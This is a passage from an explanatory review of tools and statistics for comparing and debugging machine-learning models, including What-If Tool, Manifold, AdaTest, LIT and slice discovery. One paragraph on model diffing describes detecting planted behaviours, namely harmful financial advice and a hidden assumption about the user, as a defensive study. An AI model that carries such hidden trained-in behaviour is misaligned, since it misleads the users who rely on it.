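With 50 errors each, the models could have disagreed on anywhere from 0 to 100 borrowers, and they disagree on 60. Suppose that 24 of the 30 borrowers whom only the second model got right are self-employed, although self-employed people make up a tenth of the data. Suppose also that the 30 whom only the first model got right are all salaried. The second model then makes 6 errors among the 100 self-employed borrowers, compared with the first model's 30, but 44 among the salaried, compared with 20. Anyone who read the 30 records in the lower left cell would probably notice the employment type.

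The off-diagonal cells also show whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If they contain *b* and *c* cases out of *n*, the accuracies differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and McNemar's test uses the statistic

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons between equally accurate models. If the cells held 40 and 20 cases, the accuracies would differ by two percentage points and the statistic would be 6.7, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

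The 20 borrowers whom both models got wrong are also worth inspecting. If the models' errors were unrelated, we would expect only two or three such borrowers (50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5). The excess suggests a shared cause, such as a missing feature or wrong labels.

### From a point off the diagonal to a cause

The What-If Tool can plot one model's score against the other's, and a practitioner can start with the points farthest from the diagonal. Both models may still give these cases the same label, as with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 when the threshold is 0.5. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give different labels, but the point lies almost on the diagonal. A few stray points suggest that the models treat certain kinds of people differently. If nearly all the points lie on one side, one model gives almost everybody a higher score, and the cause is more likely to be in the data or the code.

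Suppose the first model gives the self-employed baker a score of 0.41 and the second gives her 0.66. Changing her employment to "salaried" raises the first score to 0.63 and the second to 0.67, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.04. Most of the disagreement about her therefore comes from how the first model treats self-employment.

The practitioner can use the tool's overlaid curves to find which feature to edit. At the baker's own values, the two curves are 0.25 apart in every chart. If they stay parallel in a chart, changing that chart's feature alone won't remove the disagreement. The practitioner can instead look for a feature whose curves converge at another value, as the two models' predictions for Person D did when capital gain rose to 20,000.

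The next step is to find out whether the cause applies to other people. Colouring the scatterplot by capital gain would show whether others with small gains also lie above the diagonal, as D does. Wexler and colleagues don't report this check.

### The swapped measurements

In one of Wexler and colleagues' case studies, a software engineer at a large technology company compared two versions of a regression model that predicted a health metric for a patient. The inputs included an earlier measurement of the same metric and the time since then. The second version used a newer dataset, prepared with slightly different code. The engineer immediately noticed that the first model's predictions were almost always higher.

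This didn't show which model was wrong, so the engineer plotted the value to be predicted against the earlier measurement in each model's training data. In the first model's data, but not the second's, the later value was almost always higher than the earlier one, which the engineer hadn't expected. This happened because a bug in the code that built the first model's inputs swapped the first and last measurements.

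Nobody had suspected a bug, because the same code had prepared the training, validation and test data and the error metrics looked reasonable. The engineer said the model had been solving a different problem from the intended one.

Suppose patients' readings usually fall by 10, and one patient's reading fell from 80 to 70.

| Record | Earlier value | Later value | First model predicts | Second model predicts |
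|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 80 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Swapped | 70 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The first model learned from swapped records that readings rise by 10, so it makes no error on swapped test data. The second learned that they fall by 10 and makes no error on correct test data. However, the first predicts 20 more than the second on either record. This comparison exposed the bug because the two models came from different code. The first model's own test missed it because the test data contained the same mistake as the training data.

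Other checks could have found the bug too. Testing the first model on the second model's data would have produced large errors, and a plot of the first model's training data would have looked odd even without a comparison. But comparing the models gave the engineer a reason to draw that plot. If the newer code had contained the same bug, the models would probably have agreed and nobody would have looked for it.

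### Manifold's cycle

*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool from Uber that organises such comparisons into a cycle of inspection, explanation and refinement. During inspection, the user looks for a "symptom" set, such as cases that one model gets wrong and another gets right. The tool draws a chart for each class and each pair of models, with one model on each axis. A case's distance from the centre along an axis is that model's score, and its side of the centre shows whether the model predicted that class. Cases on which the models agree therefore fall in two opposite quadrants, and the rest fall in the other two. Colour shows the true class.

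To explain the symptom, the tool compares the features of the chosen cases with those of another group. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the shares of the two groups with value *v*. In the lender's data, 80% of the borrowers whom only the second model got right are self-employed, compared with 10% of all borrowers, which gives a divergence of 1.36. A two-valued feature with shares of 50% and 45% would give 0.005. A large divergence doesn't prove that the feature caused the errors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The refinement step is meant to test this, by changing the features or the model and measuring performance again.

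In their first demonstration, a data scientist had trained 12 models to tell whether Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft wrote a passage. She selected passages that one of the two best models got right and the other confidently misattributed to Lovecraft. The most frequent word in these passages was "old", which is also common in Lovecraft. Removing the word or giving it less weight might therefore help, but the researchers don't report trying either.

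In the second demonstration, on demand for hired bicycles, the user compared cases where the two best models both overestimated demand with cases where both underestimated it. The groups differed in features such as hour, temperature and wind speed, and the user turned these differences into new features for a combined model. The error measure fell from 0.357 to 0.341, or about 4%. Some of this reduction may have come from combining the models, which often reduces error by itself, and the researchers don't report results for a combined model without the new features.

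Ten practitioners at the company also gave feedback. They liked seeing two models in one display, though two data scientists initially found the negative half of the axes confusing. The evaluation recorded these opinions but did not count how many flaws people found or missed.

### Sorting predictions into sets

Manifold compares two models at a time. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for comparing more than two. The method first compares the models' predictions with one another, then with the true labels. A chart shows a bar for each combination of models that agree, with 15 combinations possible for four models. Clicking on a bar opens the cases it represents.

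The method needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Two classifiers agree if they assign the same label. For models that draw boxes around objects in images, the researchers divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and count the boxes as a match if the result is at least 0.3. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels score 50/150, or 0.33, so they match. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same boxes would count as a disagreement.

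The bars are easy to misread because the bar for a pair of models leaves out images on which other models agreed with the pair too. The researchers cite a short bar as evidence that two image classifiers with equal average precision "rarely make the same predictions", but they also report a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared predictions divided by the number of distinct predictions) of 0.82 for the pair. If each classifier gives one label per image, the two agreed on about 90% of the images.

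Some participants in the user study made a similar mistake. Eight computer science students compared four object detectors using both SetMLVis, the researchers' tool, and FiftyOne, an established tool without set charts. They had five minutes per task with each tool.

| Task | Correct with FiftyOne | Correct with SetMLVis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the two models that share the most detections | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
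| Find a car that only two models detect | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find two errors that only one model makes | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Describe a pattern in one model's false positives | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find three objects that all four models get wrong | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In the first task, participants often searched only for detections that the two models shared and the others lacked, instead of all the detections the two shared. Across the five tasks, participants succeeded with SetMLVis but failed with FiftyOne nine times, and the reverse never happened. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.004, but it assumes the answers are independent, and each participant gave several. Participants also reported less mental effort with SetMLVis.

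The study used only six images and mostly measured how well people could retrieve cases. In the fourth task, which comes closest to finding a systematic flaw, participants had to name a pattern and show three examples, which two of the researchers then judged. Nobody checked whether the pattern held for other images.

### What agreement and disagreement leave open

When two binary classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates, *d* is the share of cases on which they disagree, and *w* is the share that both get wrong, then

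*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*w*

For the lender's models, 5% + 5% = 6% + 2 × 2%. Without true labels, a practitioner knows only that *d* is 6%. This means at least one model is wrong on 3% of cases or more, but it doesn't identify that model or put a limit on *w*.

A flaw that affects both models in the same way doesn't appear among their disagreements, and their agreement can even make the wrong predictions look correct. In one of Panavas and colleagues' examples, an analyst looking for underpriced houses trusts the predictions on which five models agree. If the data doesn't record leaking roofs, all five models may overvalue the same damaged houses.

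Checking predictions against the labels reveals errors that both models share, unless the labels are wrong too, as they were for the first health model. Comparing models that differ in their data or the code that prepares it therefore helps, because different algorithms trained on the same swapped measurements would have learned the same mistake.

### Choosing between models by their explanations

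Another way to judge which model is better is to compare how sensible the reasons for their predictions are. He, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *VMS*, tested this with 16 people from the medical field, most of them early in their careers. The participants compared models that predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 14 measurements for each of the first 24 hours. They saw how much each measurement contributed to the two models' predictions, but not the models' performance figures.

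In one task, each participant chose a patient on whom two models made similar errors and said which model made more sense. Twelve preferred a neural network called M3, three preferred a random forest called M2, and one chose neither. In the sample of 40 patients they were exploring, M2 had the lower percentage error (5.86, compared with 8.02). But on a larger set of 1,475 patients, M3's was much lower (4.10, compared with 8.11).

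He and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations helped people choose the better model from a small sample. This evidence is weak because all 16 people judged the same pair of models. If they simply preferred models that used many familiar measurements, they would have chosen correctly here but might choose wrongly with another pair.

The participants also ranked four models for a group of heart patients, but the sample included only five such patients. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models' ranks differed significantly. M2 performed worst on a larger set of 126 such patients, but the participants ranked it above another model. They also disagreed about what counted as a good reason. When a model gave weight to the same measurement at several different hours, two participants saw this as a strength and two as a weakness.

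Such tests are uncommon. Of 16 earlier model-comparison tools that He and colleagues reviewed, only four had undergone a formal user study.

### Comparing answers from language models

Comparing language models is harder because a question can have many good answers. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for this. Its designers include Wexler and others who worked on the What-If Tool. Another language model, the judge, rates two answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"). The order of the answers can bias the rating, so the tool typically collects several ratings, swaps the order for half of them, and averages them.

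The tool shows which kinds of prompt each model does better on, groups the judge's reasons, and counts phrases that one model uses more. Users can then read the answers themselves. In an observational study with six Google employees, one noticed that their model answered a coding prompt with code alone, while the other model added an explanation. This employee then filtered for coding prompts and found more examples, but stressed that users need to read the answers because the judge can be wrong. In a survey of 26 users, 18 said they often read individual prompts and answers. Neither study measured whether users' conclusions were correct.

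Newer tools differ in how much text they compare. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) places two answers side by side and marks differences in wording and in the probability of each word. *Beyond One Output* (2026) proposes summarising many answers to each prompt, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *BehaviorBox* (2025) automatically finds and labels groups of words that one model predicts better than another.

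*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested two automated methods on models with known differences. Both methods compare the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and produce hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Both methods found that a model the researchers had trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The judge saw this difference on only 3.4% of the new prompts. Someone reading 30 random pairs of answers would have a 65% chance of seeing it at least once, but only an 8% chance of seeing it at least three times.

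Both methods missed the other planted difference, a model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman. The model's answers to the test prompts never stated this assumption, and few of the prompts called for it. The methods instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

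## Inspecting classifiers of text and images

Changing the baker's employment type was easy because the lender's data has a field for it. Film reviews and photographs have no fields for the properties a practitioner might want to vary, such as sarcasm in a review or snow in a photograph. The practitioner has to rewrite the sentence, find another picture, or have software generate variants, and then judge whether the new version still deserves the same label.

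### Changing one word at a time

In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) inspect a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. To see how it handled negation, they searched a set of labelled reviews for the word "not". The model was right about all 56 matches, though a model with a true error rate of about 5% on such reviews could get the same result. They then edited one negative review.

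| Sentence | Model's prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|
| "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." | Negative | Negative |
| The same without "not" | Strongly positive | Positive |
| The same with "worst" instead of "ultimate" | Mildly positive | Unclear, perhaps mildly positive |

If removing "not" from a sentence changes the prediction, the prediction depends on that word. The change doesn't reveal a flaw, because the true label changes too. It also doesn't show that the model understands negation, since a model that lowered the score of any sentence containing "not" would respond the same way.

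The third sentence is evidence against such a crude rule. If each word added or subtracted a fixed amount, replacing "ultimate" with "worst" should have made the prediction more negative, but it became positive. To confirm that "not" and "worst" interact, the practitioner would also need the score for the sentence with "worst" but without "not", which Tenney and colleagues don't report.

An edit is easier to interpret when it does not change the true label. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) reports that a commercial sentiment classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. Both sentences are positive, so the second prediction is an error. Testing whether the classifier generally has trouble with the present tense would take more verbs and sentences.

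### The Learning Interpretability Tool

Tenney and colleagues made their edits in LIT, the successor to the What-If Tool. When the user edits a sentence, LIT adds the new version to the data and records which case it came from. LIT can also create variants automatically by translating a sentence into another language and back, swapping words such as "great" and "terrible", retrieving similar sentences, or searching for small changes that flip the prediction. The user has to consider how each method affects the true label. Translating a sentence and back should preserve its meaning, so a changed prediction suggests an error, whereas an unchanged prediction is suspicious after swapping "great" for "terrible".

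LIT colours each word by its estimated importance to the prediction, to suggest which words to edit. One method of estimating importance, LIME, deletes words at random, runs the model on the shortened sentences, and fits a weighted sum to the scores. Another uses gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. This method needs access to the model's internals. For the gangster film, the colours highlighted "not" and "ultimate". The colours can't show what would happen if another word replaced "ultimate", so the edits were still necessary.

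Sometimes an existing dataset already contains the variants. Tenney and colleagues loaded Winogender, a dataset of sentences in which a pronoun refers either to a worker, such as a technician, or to someone else, such as a customer. The model had to identify which. When the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones. Changing "he" to "she" doesn't change whom the pronoun refers to, so this gap is a flaw in the model.

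LIT has since expanded beyond text classifiers. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.4 added two features for tables, partial dependence plots and a generator that looks for minimal changes to a row that flip its prediction. Version 0.5 raised the number of cases LIT could handle from about 10,000 to 100,000. Version 1.1 extended the word-level explanations to generated text by estimating how much each earlier word or sentence influenced what the model wrote next.

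Development has slowed since then. The latest version as of November 2026, PAIR's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, dates from 20 December 2024. PAIR still calls the project active, but LIT is only somewhat better maintained than the What-If Tool.

### Steering a language model towards failures

LIT's generators mostly produce variants of cases that the user has already picked. Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, AdaTest, has a language model (GPT-3 in their experiments) propose new sentences, and uses each round of failures to guide the next. A "test" in AdaTest is a sentence with an expectation, such as that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The cycle runs as follows:

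1. The user starts a topic with a few tests, which the classifier may pass.
2. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt and asks GPT-3 for more like them. It tends to put those closest to failure last, where they have the most influence.
3. It runs the suggestions, typically 25 to 150 of them, through the classifier and sorts them by how badly the classifier does.
4. The user reads the top few, rejects any with a wrong expectation, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic.
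5. The accepted tests feed into the next prompt.

One user, looking for negative sentences that the classifier mistook for positive, began with "This is not good", which got a positive score of 0. The next two sentences that the user accepted, about pizza and escargot, scored 0.28 and 0.60. The fourth, "I didn't think the eggs were very good", scored 0.94, so the classifier was confidently wrong. The last step both changed the food and added "very", so this sequence doesn't identify the cause. Testing each change separately would show which one mattered.

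Ribeiro and Lundberg first tested AdaTest against CheckList, in which testers write sentence templates and lists of words to fill the gaps. Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing had eight minutes per task to find failures in a sentiment classifier or an autocomplete model, starting from four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the rates from earlier user studies as 0.6 to 2 failures per minute for AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList.

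In a second experiment, 24 Americans without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political comments that a content-moderation model labelled as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes writing comments by hand while watching the model's predictions, then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice may explain some of this gain, because AdaTest always came second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

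Some of these failures were doubtful, however, because a tester who misjudges what a group would consider acceptable will record errors that the model didn't make. Participants also wrote comments on behalf of the opposing side, and six other people judged whether they could see themselves posting the comments written for their own side. They said yes about twice as often when the writer shared their politics.

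### Searching for images

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to images. Its tool, AdaVision, uses the model CLIP to retrieve real pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. CLIP represents texts and images as vectors (lists of numbers), so that the vector for a photo of a stop sign is close to the vector for the words "stop sign". The user types a topic, sees the closest images with the tested model's predictions, and marks a few as passes, failures or off-topic.

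For the next search, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images at random. A failure that the model made with 90% confidence is 19 times as likely to be picked as a pass with the same confidence. The tool averages their vectors with random weights to get *q*ᵢ and combines this with the vector of the topic's name, *q*ₜ:

*q* = [sin((1 − λ)α) *q*ᵢ + sin(λα) *q*ₜ] / sin α

Here α is the angle between the two vectors and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The tool searches by the topic's name alone when λ = 1 and by the pictures alone when λ = 0. With values in between, it finds images that still fit the topic but look more like earlier failures. GPT-3 generates suggestions for further topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

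Forty people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or a related field tested an image classifier, an object detector or a captioning model. Each did one round with AdaVision and one with a plain search of the same images by topic name, in random order, with 15 to 20 minutes per round. They found almost twice as many failures with AdaVision. Using AdaVision, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic with the required number of failures (eight or ten, depending on the task), compared with 16 using the plain search. Twelve found two or more such topics with AdaVision, compared with one using the plain search.

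Participants found, for example, that the classifier tended to predict a microwave wherever there was a kitchen countertop, and that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. These topic names are guesses about the cause of the errors. A photo of a banana on a countertop may also differ from other banana photos in lighting, the size of the banana and what else is in the room. A practitioner could check whether the countertop is the cause by photographing the same banana on it and then on a plain table in the same light.

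### Why the failures found don't show how common failures are

Like the selection rules designed to pick out errors, AdaTest and AdaVision show users far more failures than they would see in ordinary use. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 4% of sentences on some topic. If a tool generates 100 such sentences and shows the user the five on which the classifier did worst, four of the five will typically be errors. An earlier set of CheckList tests that included clearly positive sentences had found a 4% error rate for the sentiment classifier in Ribeiro and Lundberg's study, which is consistent with participants finding many errors on the same topic.

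Gao and colleagues therefore measured the failure rate again on fresh images. They took 30 topics that AdaVision users, including one of the researchers, had found for six kinds of object. They searched for each topic by name, left out images that users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fit. The classifier failed on 28.5% of them on average, compared with 1.3% for generic photos of the same objects. So the flaws were real, but even in these topics the classifier was right more than 70% of the time. The number of photos a flaw affects also depends on how common its topic is. If 2% of banana photos showed a countertop, a failure rate of 28.5% on those photos would affect about 0.6% of all banana photos.

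The researchers then trained the classifier on 20 images from each topic, which raised its accuracy on new images from those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of generic photos from the same collection raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the flaws. This weakens the evidence that the researchers had found specific, correctable flaws.

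Users can also bias the search themselves. Rastogi and colleagues extended AdaTest so that users could ask for sentences in their own words, and had six practitioners try it for 30 minutes each, without comparing it to another tool. The practitioners found 0.83 failures per minute. One of them, who was testing whether a sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons, asked for sentences that expressed that bias. The classifier could be right to label those negative, so the participant also needed neutral sentences about Mormons. Two others, who were testing whether a chatbot could do simple arithmetic, didn't save the questions it answered correctly, so nobody could tell from their saved tests how often it failed.

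Rastogi and colleagues also gave users a "Not sure" option for cases where the right answer was unclear. One participant used it for a sentence about a single mother working to support her children, which the classifier had labelled positive.

### Language models that edit their own inputs

A practitioner can ask a language model used as a classifier what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers are accurate in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Seven models made predictions from short descriptions, for example whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. The researchers then asked each model to change the description so that its prediction would be reversed. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so the researchers ran them all and knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

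On the income task, 97% of the edits reversed the prediction, but they were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often raised a house's predicted price above $1.5 million by choosing the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits that were too small, and only 36% of their edits on the income task reversed the prediction. Across all three tasks, they found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a practitioner can check any edit by giving the edited description to the model in a new conversation and seeing whether the prediction changes.

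Studies of longer texts can't try every possible edit, so they use other measures. *iFlip* (2026) measures how often the edits change the prediction, how close the new text stays to the original in meaning, and how fluent it is. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which covers ten models, calculates closeness from the number of edits needed to turn the original text *x* into the new text *x*′:

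1 − edit distance(*x*, *x*′) / length of the longer text

Both edits to the gangster review changed the prediction, and both score 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 if we count in words, so these measures can't show whether a change in the prediction was correct. The study's third measure, the share of the edits that fall on words people had marked as evidence for the label, is more useful for finding flaws. If changing other words reverses the prediction while the true label stays the same, the model is probably relying on something it shouldn't.

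### Removing a pattern but keeping the label

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to look for this kind of reliance. In one of its tasks, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negative words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions, so the classifier may learn to respond to those words instead of the meaning.

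In their method, a language model suggests such patterns and writes a short program for each one that checks any text for it. The researchers keep the patterns statistically associated with a label. Another model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the true label, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks the label. If the classifier's average probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant, the researchers conclude that the classifier was using the pattern.

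They tested ten patterns on two classifiers built from the language models BERT and RoBERTa. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of contradiction about tenfold, but the edits showed that neither classifier relied on it, which counting patterns in the data could not have shown.

But a human check of 100 accepted edits found that six had changed the true label. If a classifier ignored the pattern but correctly changed its answer on those six, its average probability could drop by as much as 6 points, twice the cut-off. The method cleared several patterns, so the error can't always be that large, but a drop of only a few points is weak evidence until someone has read the edited sentences.

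An edit that keeps the label can also change more than the intended pattern. Removing "never" may make a sentence shorter or less emphatic, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that no edit can hold everything else fixed. They also often removed several patterns at once, so the drop in probability is only an upper limit on the effect of each. To check whether other changes caused the drop, a practitioner can rewrite the same sentences about as heavily while keeping "never". If the probability drops just as much, removing "never" probably didn't cause the original drop.

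## From a few cases to a claim about a group

Suppose a practitioner reads all 50 of the first lending model's errors and notices that ten involve people who rent their homes. These ten records don't establish that the model is bad at judging renters, because that claim also covers the renters it judged correctly, whom someone reading only errors never sees. Developers act on the wider claim, and may collect more data on renters or stop using the model for them. If the claim is false, they have wasted the effort and the real flaw remains.

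### How people arrive at a hypothesis

Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, describe how data scientists work out what a model has learned. They treat it as a form of "sensemaking", a term from Pirolli and Card's 2005 model of how analysts gather information and build an explanation from it. Rastogi and colleagues, who used the framework to extend AdaTest, list its four stages as surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. For the lender, they might look like this:

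1. The practitioner collects cases in which the model did something unexpected, such as rejecting the baker.
2. The practitioner sorts these cases into categories, such as renters and self-employed people.
3. The practitioner turns a category into a hypothesis, such as "the model underrates self-employed applicants".
4. The practitioner looks for evidence for and against the hypothesis in further cases.

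Cabrera and colleagues built AIFinnity, a tool based on these stages, for models that handle images and text. Ten data scientists used it to choose an image-captioning model while thinking aloud. The researchers found that the tool's workflow matched the participants' thinking, and that participants discovered and checked a variety of model behaviours. This is weak evidence that people work this way unprompted, because the tool led them through the stages.

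Rastogi and colleagues watched six experts, each with more than seven years' experience of studying the social effects of algorithms, look for failures in a sentiment classifier. The experts mostly began with a category they already had in mind rather than a surprising case. One tested negation after remembering research showing that models handle it badly. Another asked for clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, found no failures, and moved on to "slightly positive" ones. Starting from known weaknesses is efficient, but it is unlikely to reveal flaws that nobody has thought of, and finding those is the main reason for reading individual cases.

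Categories can also shift as people read. Rastogi and colleagues cite research on "concept evolution", in which people's idea of the correct label changes while they are labelling. A practitioner who started out counting only long-term tenants as renters may be including lodgers by the fortieth record, and would need to sort the early records again.

The software affects which hypotheses people form. Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, had 60 people look for gender bias in an image-captioning model, using one of three interfaces. People who could mask parts of a picture tested particular visual cues in detail, while those who could filter the captions found broader differences in how the model wrote about men and women. Editing a case and slicing the data differ in much the same way, so a practitioner who uses only one of them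 will probably miss some kinds of flaw.

In practice, many teams never reach the assessment stage. In *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023), 18 practitioners described how they evaluate models. Eleven made up inputs to probe for failures. Ten built test sets to find out how common a suspected failure was, and the other eight all wanted to but did not. Twelve worked in teams that received user complaints through customer service, and they found these hard to reproduce because most were one-off or vague.

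### The performance gap

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give a definition that makes such hypotheses testable. If *G* is the group of all cases that fit a description, the performance gap is

Gap(*G*) = accuracy on all cases − accuracy on *G*

A hypothesis that the model underperforms on *G* counts as correct if the gap is larger than a chosen threshold of 20 percentage points.

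The lender's model classifies 95% of the 1,000 borrowers correctly. Whether the ten misclassified renters point to a flaw depends on how many of the borrowers are renters.

| Renters in the data | Errors among them | Accuracy for renters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 75% | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 | 95% | 0 points |
| 400 | 10 | 97.5% | −2.5 points |

The practitioner reads the same ten records in all three situations, and the description fits them equally well. But with 200 renters the model does no worse on them than on anyone else, and with 400 it does better. The general rule is

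error rate in *G* = overall error rate × (*G*'s share of the errors / *G*'s share of all cases)

Reading errors shows how many come from a group, but calculating the group's error rate also requires knowing the group's size. Self-employed people account for 30 of the 50 errors and a tenth of the borrowers. Since the overall error rate is 5%, theirs is 5% × (60% / 10%) = 30%, which is 25 points higher.

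Because "all cases" in the definition includes the group itself, a large group pulls the average towards its own accuracy. If *q* is the group's share of the data, the gap equals (1 − *q*) times the difference in accuracy between everyone else and the group. For a group that makes up half the data, the gap is half that difference. A fixed threshold also rules out large groups when the model is accurate. With 50 errors among 1,000 borrowers, no group of more than 200 can have a gap of 20 points, even if it contains every error. A practitioner should report the group's size along with the gap, because a 10-point gap affecting 300 people may matter more than a 25-point gap affecting 20.

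A gap also doesn't show what caused it. Self-employed people's incomes may vary more from year to year, which would make their repayments harder for any model to predict. Or the model may lower their scores because they are self-employed. Editing the employment field, as with the baker, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### An experiment with 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues wanted to know how often people's hypotheses are correct when they form them by looking at a model's failures. They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects in photographs and planted no flaws in it, so any weakness people found had arisen naturally. The five kinds of object they used were airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each one, they considered only photos that contained the object, so every error was a failure to detect it.

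Participants saw slices of photos, which the researchers made in three ways. One method drew photos at random from the model's errors. The other two, Domino and PlaneSpot, are slice discovery algorithms, which look for groups of similar cases with many errors without anyone naming the groups in advance. Both represent each image as a vector and cluster the images by vector and by how the model did on them. Domino uses vectors from CLIP, the model AdaVision uses to search for pictures, and picks the clusters where predictions and true labels differ most. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's internal activations and confidence. It ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large groups.

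Each method produced four slices for each object, for a total of 60. Fifteen computer science students with some training or experience in machine learning each looked at 12 slices. For each slice, they saw 20 photos with the model's errors outlined in red, 40 random photos of the same object, and the model's overall accuracy on that object. They described one group on which they thought the model underperformed, marked the photos that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

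To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photos of the object by how well they matched the description. They checked the top 80 by eye and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching photos for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44, some of which may have described real but rare weaknesses.

| How the slice was made | Hypotheses with a gap of at least 20 points | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
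|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The three methods ranked in the same order when the researchers changed the threshold. The researchers had developed PlaneSpot themselves, which makes Domino's better result more believable. But each method had only 20 slices, and three people described each slice, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 136 independent results.

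### A good fit doesn't make a hypothesis true

PlaneSpot's slices seemed as coherent as Domino's. Participants found photos from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, with no significant difference between the two. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photos for both algorithms. Yet about half of the PlaneSpot hypotheses were wrong.

Johnson and colleagues tested this relationship on the slices from the two algorithms. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. The correlation between the number of photos a description fitted and the size of the gap was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

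The likely reason is that the algorithms look for errors. If a model misses a fifth of giraffes beside zebras and a fifth of all other giraffes, an algorithm can still put together 20 photos of giraffes beside zebras, most of them errors. Anyone looking at this slice would describe it correctly but wrongly conclude that the model misses giraffes more often beside zebras, because the slice leaves out most of the photos in which the model found the giraffe beside a zebra. Someone who reads through a list of errors faces the same problem.

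Readers also described the same slices differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. In one case where they agreed, everyone noticed that the broccoli was on pizza. Disagreement could be useful, since three colleagues who read the same errors separately may come up with three hypotheses to test. But it also means one person's explanation of a set of failures is often just one of several that fit.

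### How reliable the scoring was

The researchers' verdicts on the hypotheses are also estimates. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 13 points with a sample of 15 photos and about 8 points with 40. The researchers could easily have misjudged hypotheses with a true gap near 20 points.

The search for matching photos adds a bias because CLIP tends to find clear, typical pictures. The model detected the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each group with the 100 typical photos instead of the whole class, reasoning that the same bias affects both groups. This choice can reverse the result. If the model were right about 65% of the photos that matched a hypothesis about broccoli, its accuracy on them would be 23 points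 lower than on the typical photos but 7 points higher than on all broccoli photos.

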